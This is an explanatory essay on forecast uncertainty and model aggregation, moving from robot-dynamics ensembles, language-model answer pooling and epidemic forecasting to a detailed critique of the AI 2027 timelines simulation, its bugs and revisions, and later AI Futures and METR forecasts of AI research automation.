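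If the stated uncertainty were correct and the errors were bell-shaped, 68% of outcomes would be within one standard deviation of the forecast. Singh measured the actual share over the first 100 steps. The first two rows of the table use the network that the original developers released. The other rows use networks that Singh trained and then tested on recordings not used in training.

| Ensemble | Input at each step | Outcomes within one standard deviation |
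|---|---|---|
| Released network, shared trunk | Average of all members | 4.6% |
| Released network, shared trunk | Each member's own prediction | 33% |
| Singh's networks, shared trunk | Each member's own prediction | 42% |
| Singh's networks, trained independently | Each member's own prediction | 48% |

Training complete networks independently also reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8. In a smaller test on four stretches of recording, it reduced the ratio by a factor of 2.0, and coverage with separate inputs rose from 46% to 60%. But the shared-trunk ensemble's spread at 100 steps had been 13 times too small in that test, so halving the ratio would still leave the spread several times too small. The independent networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, which may explain part of their advantage.

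The independent networks' squared error was 2.6 times what their spread implied even one step ahead, before errors could accumulate. They had the same design and learned from the same recordings, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

The spread still showed which forecasts were more likely to be wrong. In the released network, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90 over 100 steps. Singh also corrected the size of the spread by multiplying it by a factor calculated from past errors for each forecast length. This restored the 68% coverage, but the range that should have covered 95% of outcomes covered only 84% at 100 steps, because large errors were more common than in a bell curve. All these results come from one robot with one way of walking.

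### Thirty answers from a language model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 language models to estimate quantities that people cannot easily look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions and measured the errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

They divided the error of answer k to question j into three parts:

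error = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's average bias over all the questions, c_j is the additional error shared by all its answers to question j, and u_jk is the random part of one answer. Averaging repeated answers to a question reduces only u_jk. If a model's answers to a question are typically 100 times too high, asking it again will give more answers about 100 times too high.

In the median model, the shared part c_j accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors. Teams of 30 answers from the same model therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single answer, and the largest reduction for any model was 5.4%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. By the effective-number formula, 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

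Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for the error that a team's answers shared on each question, the remaining errors had almost no correlation. Someone who checked only whether those remaining errors were independent would have missed the shared error.

Two further tests show that the spread can change a lot with almost no change in accuracy. In one, the members of each team of five read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Disagreement within teams fell by 93%, but their shared error on each question hardly changed. In the other, the researchers raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. Disagreement more than quadrupled, while the error of the team average stayed almost the same. In both tests, the spread would have misled a user who took it as a measure of uncertainty.

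Mixing different models helped more. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič examined did significantly better than a team made only from the most accurate model. Among the mixtures of five models, the team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy and little on the correlation between their errors.

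This limits the case for rewarding independence. A different model is useful only if its independence outweighs any loss of accuracy, and in this group the independence usually didn't. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and could not use extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

### Pooling or picking a winner

Comparing the pooled forecast with the best single model understates how useful pooling is, because an agency has to choose a forecast before anyone knows which model will be best. In the COVID-19 evaluation, the pooled forecast's absolute error was 0.66 times the baseline's, compared with 0.87 for the median model, a reduction of about 24%. Nine of the 26 other models scored no better than the baseline, and the worst had about three times the baseline's score. The pooled forecast was the only one that beat the baseline in every location.

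The pooled forecast was also consistent. Cramer and colleagues ranked the models for each place, week and forecast length, and it was the only one in the top half more than 75% of the time, although it came first less often than any other. It could still do badly in important weeks. In early December 2020, 15 of 26 other models made better forecasts four weeks ahead.

For flu, the pooled forecast has usually been near the top but not first. It came second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In 2023–24, UMass-flusion was the only one of 28 models to beat it. For 2024–25, Delphi reports an average score of 140.8 for the pooled forecast and 128.6 for the best model, PSI-PROF (lower is better). An agency that had switched to UMass-flusion after 2023–24 would therefore not have had the best model in 2024–25.

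A compromise is to keep all the models but give more weight to those that have recently done well. Frutos and colleagues tested six such methods, each using scores from the past two, four or six weeks to calculate either a weighted median or a weighted average. In each season, at least one method beat the simple median, but not the same one each time. The weighted median based on six weeks of scores did better than the simple median in the first two seasons and worse in the third.

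The weighted averages were riskier than the simple median. For national admissions in 2022–23, their scores were 2.3 to 3.6 times as bad as the simple median's. In 2024–25, two of them were the best national methods, scoring about 20% better than the simple median. Frutos and colleagues think the simple median may be the best choice until one of the alternatives outperforms it more consistently.

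## The AI 2027 timelines model

Forecasters of when AI will overtake the best human programmers have no earlier cases to learn from, as flu forecasters do, because it can happen only once. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described the simulation that supported the story's dates.

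The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer 30 times as fast. Such a coder needs so little computing power that 5% of the company's total could run 30 copies for every research engineer on the staff. The simulation drew most of its inputs at random, but the number that bent the growth curve upwards had the same value in every run that used it.

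### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The simulation extended a trend measured by METR, a research non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI is often much quicker.

METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

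ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and α and β are fitted parameters. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is ln 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter, and in METR's data it is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

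An AI with a two-hour horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days compared with 212 for the 50% horizon.

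### From a horizon to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic asked how long the 80% horizon would have to be for an AI to count as a superhuman coder, and when it would get there. These were Lifland's inputs, with a work-year of 2,000 hours:

| Input | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| Horizon needed | 10 work-years | 1 work-month to 1,200 work-years |
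| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Shortening of each later doubling time, in runs where growth speeds up | 10% | Fixed |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their own public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work. He raised it to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people METR timed were not the world's best programmers. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months.

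In each run, the model sampled a type of growth and a value for every input that had a range. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's chances were 50%, 40% and 10%.

The simulation then allowed for AI speeding up AI research. It first calculated how many months the remaining progress would take at the 2024 rate. It then moved forward a day at a time, with algorithms improving m times as fast as in 2024. In Lifland's central case, m rose from 1.1 to 8.5:

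m = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

where x is the fraction of the progress already made. Algorithms accounted for half of all progress and computing power for the other half. AI assistance did not speed up the growth of computing power, so the overall pace was (m + 1)/2. Halfway to the goal, m was 3.06 and the overall pace was about twice that of 2024. Over the whole path, these formulas cut the time needed to about 52%, so 73 months of progress at the 2024 rate would take 38. Even the runs with a "constant" doubling time therefore accelerated in calendar time.

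Lifland's median arrival date was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027. A second method, which Lifland trusted more, added up estimates of how long AI would take to overcome a series of obstacles, such as working in huge codebases or without automatic feedback. It gave Lifland a median of December 2028.

Lifland and Jurkovic both allowed for what the models left out in their own forecasts. Lifland's median date for the arrival of superhuman coders was then 2030, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Schwarz writes in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, had a later median, 2033.

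### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic described the accelerating growth in words but gave no equation for the horizon over time. The equation follows from adding up the doubling times. Let the first doubling take T0, and let each later one take a fraction a less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

t = T0 + T0(1 − a) + … + T0(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹ = T0·[1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a.

Solving for n gives

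n = ln(1 − a·t/T0) / ln(1 − a).

After n doublings the horizon is H0·2ⁿ, where H0 is its starting value, so

H(t) = H0·(1 − a·t/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when a is 0.10), so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero, and it becomes infinite at t = T0/a. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a = 0.10, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

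This table shows how long the horizon takes to reach 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, without any speed-up from AI research. The last column uses a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

| a | Months to target, from 15 minutes | Months until the horizon is infinite | Months to target, from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 37 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 90 | 84 |
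| 0 | 73 | Never | 234 |

Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds more than 13 years when the doubling time is constant, but only about 8 months when a is 0.10.

The curve also reduces the effect of disagreement about the target. Lifland's central threshold was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. With a = 0.10, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months. Both forecasters' medians fell in 2027 partly because a large share of their runs used a curve on which the threshold hardly matters.

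### Fixed inputs

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the simulation and its code, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the parameter a at 10% with little explanation, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. The table supports this objection, since moving a from 0.15 to 0.05 delays arrival by almost two years, and the April ensemble included none of that uncertainty.

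Lifland's May update, which came before the critique, had already added a range for a, and this moved the median by only about one month. That small shift doesn't show that a is unimportant, because a range on both sides of 10% makes some runs earlier and others later, which can widen the forecast without moving its median. But the update also showed that the biggest problem was in the model's structure. The largest change, 13 months, came from rewriting the equations so that research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, which no range for a could have reproduced.

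titotal also reported a test by a Reddit user, who started the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival moved only to 2035, and the single most likely date was still in 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, answered that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time. If the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, a much less capable AI should have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve should move to the right, so that its doubling time is still 4.5 months when it passes 15 minutes. On the shifted curve with a = 0.10, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

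This answers the nanosecond test well, but it leaves the date of the infinite horizon at T0/a, so the forecast in these runs still depended mainly on two numbers. One came from a judgement about which of several measured trends would continue, and the other came mostly from intuition.

The starting value of 15 minutes had no range either. The AI Futures Project replied that adding one would have little effect, which is probably true of the predicted date. But that part of the scale also needs care because difficulty doesn't rise evenly there. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is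 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The simulation started in the middle of this easy stretch. Crossing it may have caused some of the fast growth just before 2025. If so, a doubling time measured there would be too short for the harder stretch that followed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall.

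### Reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth

titotal argued that neither data nor theory justified giving this particular curve a 40–45% chance. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that horizons seemed to be doubling every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with 7 months over the longer period. But that rested on a few AI systems, and it could equally mean that growth had switched to a faster constant rate. Another of their arguments, about companies releasing new models sooner after training, actually implied slower growth, and they withdrew it.

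The AI Futures Project now relies mainly on two conceptual arguments. One, which METR's researchers had also made, concerns an AI that can do every task human experts can, whatever its length, at least 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon is infinite by definition. A horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate is always finite, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

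The argument is sound if success rates stay above 80% for tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project thinks this is likely but accepts that they might eventually drop below 80%. Even if they don't, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, but the April simulation applied the acceleration from the first doubling in every run that included it.

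The other argument is that tasks that take years depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialist knowledge. An AI that learns these planning and checking skills well enough for a one-year project can probably use them on a two-year project. titotal thought the opposite was more likely for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.

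Lifland checked the 10% figure against his intuition by estimating how much easier later doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of hours-long with weeks-long tasks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, and his comparison of weeks-long with years-long tasks implied about 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% reduction was too large for short tasks and too small for long ones. He found no better curve that was equally simple.

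Later evidence favours fast growth. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. The skills argument should work best on such tasks, so this growth is weaker evidence about the rest of an engineer's job.

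### Running the model backwards

A model of how AI progress changes over time should also work for the past. The equations failed this test when titotal ran them backwards from 2025, which is called a backcast. They implied that m was about 0.6 in 2022. Since m compares research that uses AI with research that doesn't, a value below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. With this slowdown included, the accelerating curve also fitted METR's historical horizons badly.

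The AI Futures Project traced the failure to a bug. Lifland had meant the *benefit* from AI, m − 1, to grow by a constant percentage, but the code applied that growth to m itself. The intended formula was

m = 1 + 0.1 × 75^x,

which never falls below 1, however far back it goes. Halfway to the goal it gives 1.87 instead of 3.06. Over the whole path it reduces the time needed to about 65% instead of 52%, so 73 months of progress at the 2024 rate would take 48 months instead of 38. In the full simulation, the correction alone moved the median about nine months later.

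One comparison with past data revealed the mistake, which more runs would not have done because they all used the same line of code. After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted the historical horizons well and the constant-doubling curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project said the good fit was largely luck, since they had not tried a backcast before publishing. They also argued that backcasts should not be given too much weight, because the early measurements are few and come from very short tasks.

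### A fit that the code never used

The second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and forecast when AI would match the best human score on it. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past scores, and the curve reached the best human score in 2026. They assumed a maximum score about a third higher than the best human's. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve had almost levelled off by 2025, below the best human score. The data could not settle which maximum was right, because scores that follow a logistic curve give little information about its maximum until growth has clearly slowed.

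titotal then found that the fit did not enter the code at all. The simulation drew the date from a range that each forecaster had chosen, which for Lifland was September 2025 to January 2031. The AI Futures Project answered that these ranges were in the write-up and that the fitted curve had informed them. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left them out, but maintained that readers would think the fitted curve had produced the results. The AI Futures Project reworded the passage and largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had served no purpose.

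Using judgement was reasonable because so little could be inferred from the data. But a reader who saw a curve drawn through measurements could mistake the spread of the simulation's results for statistical uncertainty around that curve.

The published graph of the *AI 2027* trajectory had a similar problem. It was a separate illustration rather than an output of the simulation, and its caption gave each doubling as 15% easier instead of 10%. The AI Futures Project later found that another bug had made the curve rise too quickly in 2025, and apologised.

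### Two curves through the same points

titotal's most general objection would apply to a simulation without any bugs. METR had only 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the accelerating curve from the simulation, and its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a = 0.084. In the other, growth sped up more gently and never became infinite. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. By 2030, the first gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a few months.

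titotal also drew six futures that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than others. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, and in one, where progress levels off, they never arrive. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said that it could have appeared on their own blog.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation included three types of growth, so it varied structure more than a forecast based on a single curve would. But each type had one fixed form, and the simulation did not include the gentler curve or one that levels off.

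### Corrections, and the case for publishing

Fixing the bug and making the other improvements moved Lifland's median for the horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It then replaced the simulation with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later.

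The original 80% range ran to 2039, so it was wide enough to cover this particular error, and the corrected median fell well within it. The probability for 2027, which supported the scenario's title, was much less robust. The AI Futures Project considers a 30% chance large enough to justify the same warning. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference would matter to someone choosing between a two-year and a five-year plan.

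titotal does not object to rough models as such, but to people making life decisions based on them. On this view, precise yearly forecasts make people overconfident, and it is better to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid having a view on AI timelines. Someone who enrols in law school invests heavily now in a career that lasts decades, implicitly betting that AI will not soon do most legal work. The alternative to a flawed model is usually an intuition that nobody else can inspect. Publishing the model let readers see where the dates came from and critics find the errors. The Project also compared the scenario to military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful for planning even though no real war would follow the script.

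*The practical value of flawed models* also argues that extreme uncertainty should leave a real chance of very capable AI within a few decades. It objects that titotal criticises the few people who may be overreacting, when far more people are not preparing at all. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi sees the exchange as a success for publishing, since a detailed wrong answer drew a detailed correction.

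These are strong reasons to publish the model but weaker reasons to rely on its output, because the corrections came months after *AI 2027* had reached a very large audience. Making a plan that is robust to uncertainty still requires some idea of how likely the early dates are, so titotal's advice doesn't remove the need for a forecast. Lifland made a sensible compromise by treating the simulation as one piece of evidence and moving his personal median later to allow for mistakes he had not yet found.

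### Grading the 2025 predictions

The *AI 2027* scenario made many specific predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with what happened and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the transition to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

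The results varied widely between measures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of in June as predicted.

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58–66%, while the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging over categories. They later added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%. That update removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from grading different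 predictions.

The forecasters graded themselves, but they published their data and reported unfavorable results. Events moving at 65–90% of the predicted pace is a good record for a story with so many specific claims. Many people who dismissed the scenario in 2025 would have expected a much lower figure.

Accurate predictions in the story are weak evidence for the simulation, because the story followed one early path while the simulation gave a wide range of dates. The actual 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulated run that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the misdrawn graph, so whether the forecast looks accurate depends on which curve represents it.

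The early data also cannot test the disputed part of the model. This table continues the earlier example, again without any research speed-up:

| Months after the start | Horizon with a constant doubling time | Horizon with a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 5 work-years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

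At the end of 2025, nine months after the start, the two curves differed by about five minutes. An AI exactly on schedule would have confirmed the 4.5-month doubling time but given almost no information about whether doublings were getting faster. World3's scenarios were just as hard to tell apart during the years of growth.

The curves separate just where the measurements stop being reliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted that few of the tasks were too hard for the newest models. Then, in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last model on METR's chart is Claude Mythos, which METR added that month.

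The arrival date will not show which account of AI progress is right, either. Suppose a superhuman coder appears in the autumn of 2028, about 41 or 42 months after the forecast. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives that date if the necessary horizon is one work-month, and the accelerating curve gives it if the necessary horizon is 1,200 work-years. Both would have predicted the date accurately from opposite assumptions about how AI improves and how much improvement coding requires. A late arrival would be just as ambiguous, because the simulation gave some chance to dates after 2039 and assumed that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI down. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need tasks that take people weeks or months, and enough of them to see whether each doubling comes sooner than the last.

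## The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Model replaced the simulation behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. It has 33 parameters and covers the path from automated coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project warned that only some of the parameter values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In April, August and November 2026, the forecasters moved their forecast dates earlier.

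### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It grows as the company buys chips and its researchers find better methods.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI requires, then calculates when the company will have it. Slower growth in chips or staff may delay that date, while AI that already helps with research brings it forward.

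The next stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. An Automated Coder sets up experiments quickly but may be poor at choosing them, so the model includes a separate skill called research taste. This skill covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A SAR matches the best human researcher in research taste, and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers. This stage takes longer if the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

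After that, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. On the way it becomes a top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best experts at virtually every mental task, and then a superintelligence. The model defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The length of this last stage depends on whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of capability needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If better research taste also doubles the AI's monthly output each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9, then 6.75, and all the doublings fit within four years, however many follow. If better taste raises monthly output by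 only 1.2 times, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, so progress slows and the explosion dies out. With Lifland's parameters, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%.

### A later date and a wider range

The AI Futures Project pushed back its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, and attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

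Lifland then moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for errors he had not found and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model does not treat separately. He had also allowed for unfound errors in the 2025 simulation, and now thought that adjustment had been right. He moved the date for a 90% chance from 2062 to 2085, and his 10% date was mid-2027. Kokotajlo's intuition was that coding automation was at most five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

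Widening a forecast to allow for unknown mistakes is sensible, but nobody can calculate how much to widen it. Lifland also widened his almost entirely toward later dates. He had good reason to, since bugs in the 2025 simulation had made its dates too early, but the next large surprise pointed to earlier dates.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

One of the model's inputs sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, the disputed quantity that the April 2025 simulation had fixed at 10%. Thomas Kwa reported in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, that this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons too poorly defined to settle its value, and built a smaller model that does not use them:

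dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / [1 + (E / CS)^v]

Here S is software efficiency, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%. People do only the tasks that AI cannot, so when f is 99%, the same staff complete 100 times as much work.

Research becomes about 2.6 times as fast, rather than 100 times, because it also needs computing power. The 2.6 comes from 100^α, with α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges. The parameter β sets how much harder each software improvement is than the last, and v sets how quickly extra effective compute turns into automation.

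A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. He also assumed that AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the research tasks. With the middle values for that share and for v, reaching 99% of the tasks takes about two million times as much effective compute, or 5.7 years at the 2026 pace. Across Kwa's range for v, the time ranges from 3.0 to 8.4 years.

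The full model's median is 2032, a little later than the rough calculation gives, because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve. Only β and v had large effects on the date. Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

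### What the smaller model can confirm

Kwa left out accelerating time horizons, separate research taste and the possibility that AI does 100% of the work. The date was still in the early 2030s, so it does not depend on those features. This answers part of titotal's criticism, since the 2025 simulation had relied heavily on a curve that becomes infinite.

The two models share most of their other assumptions. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, approximated its forecast of computing power after 2030, and took the parameter values partly from other AI timelines models. Both models assume that the automation of real research increases steadily with effective compute. Kwa named that relationship and the measurement of software progress as the two main uncertainties, and an error in either would distort both models' forecasts in the same way. As with climate models that share code, agreement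 between the two models is weak evidence for the assumptions they share.

The agreement is also loose. Changing one parameter can move the model's answer from 2028 to 2049, so it will overlap with many simpler models. And the dates refer to different events. An Automated Coder does all of a company's coding, while Kwa's milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development.

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions converge, and that disagreement between models helps to identify the assumptions that matter most. They recommend averaging several models, as weather forecasters and epidemiologists do. That is good advice when the assumptions really do differ. But weather forecasters can also use past outcomes to weight the models, and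 Jackson and colleagues accept that there are no such outcomes for catastrophic AI risks.

Correlations between parameters are another reason to prefer small models. Parameters often rise and fall together, and the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and 33 form 528. Most risk models treat their parameters as independent, and Kwa's model draws nearly all of its inputs independently. If fast software progress tends to come with fast automation, independent draws produce too few very early and very late dates.

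Methods with less in common offer a better check. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described a crude one that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, it reaches $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain and gives 2034. These dates are close to Kwa's, although the methods start from different data. But every earlier fast-growing industry has levelled off, and brain comparisons have produced very different dates, including 2050 in a well-known 2020 version.

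### Three anchors in one model

The first revision came in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's, which by then was early 2032, to mid-2030. The time horizons of new AI systems had continued to follow the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, after being impressed by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6.

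In a plain extrapolation, ten doublings take 40 months at the new pace instead of 55. Cutting the required horizon to a third shortens the extrapolation by another six months. The faster pace came from measurements and the shorter horizon from an impression of one product, but both enter the simulation as the same kind of number.

By August the forecasters had found two alternatives to the time horizon for estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One was the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they preferred, was coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains the idea with a model that has only three parameters. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the time remaining is

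D × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Together they give a date 21 months later, in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other values that the update discusses.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
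| Uplift now is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift now is 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months, from the same company's surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters much less than the required time horizon did, which is an improvement, but the present uplift is hard to measure. The METR study's figure is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, on the other hand, may overestimate their own gains.

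All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found surprising and called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. The agreement reduces the worry that the dates were an artefact of a badly defined time horizon. But each anchor only sets how much effective compute is needed, and the forecasters then use the same model each time to calculate when the company will have it. The anchors are also not independent measurements, since better coding tools both save engineers time and earn more revenue.

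Three forecasters who used the same model still disagreed by decades about the late end of the range. These were their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as technically possible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
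| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### A speed-up that the model had nearly ruled out

From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

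The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. That share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

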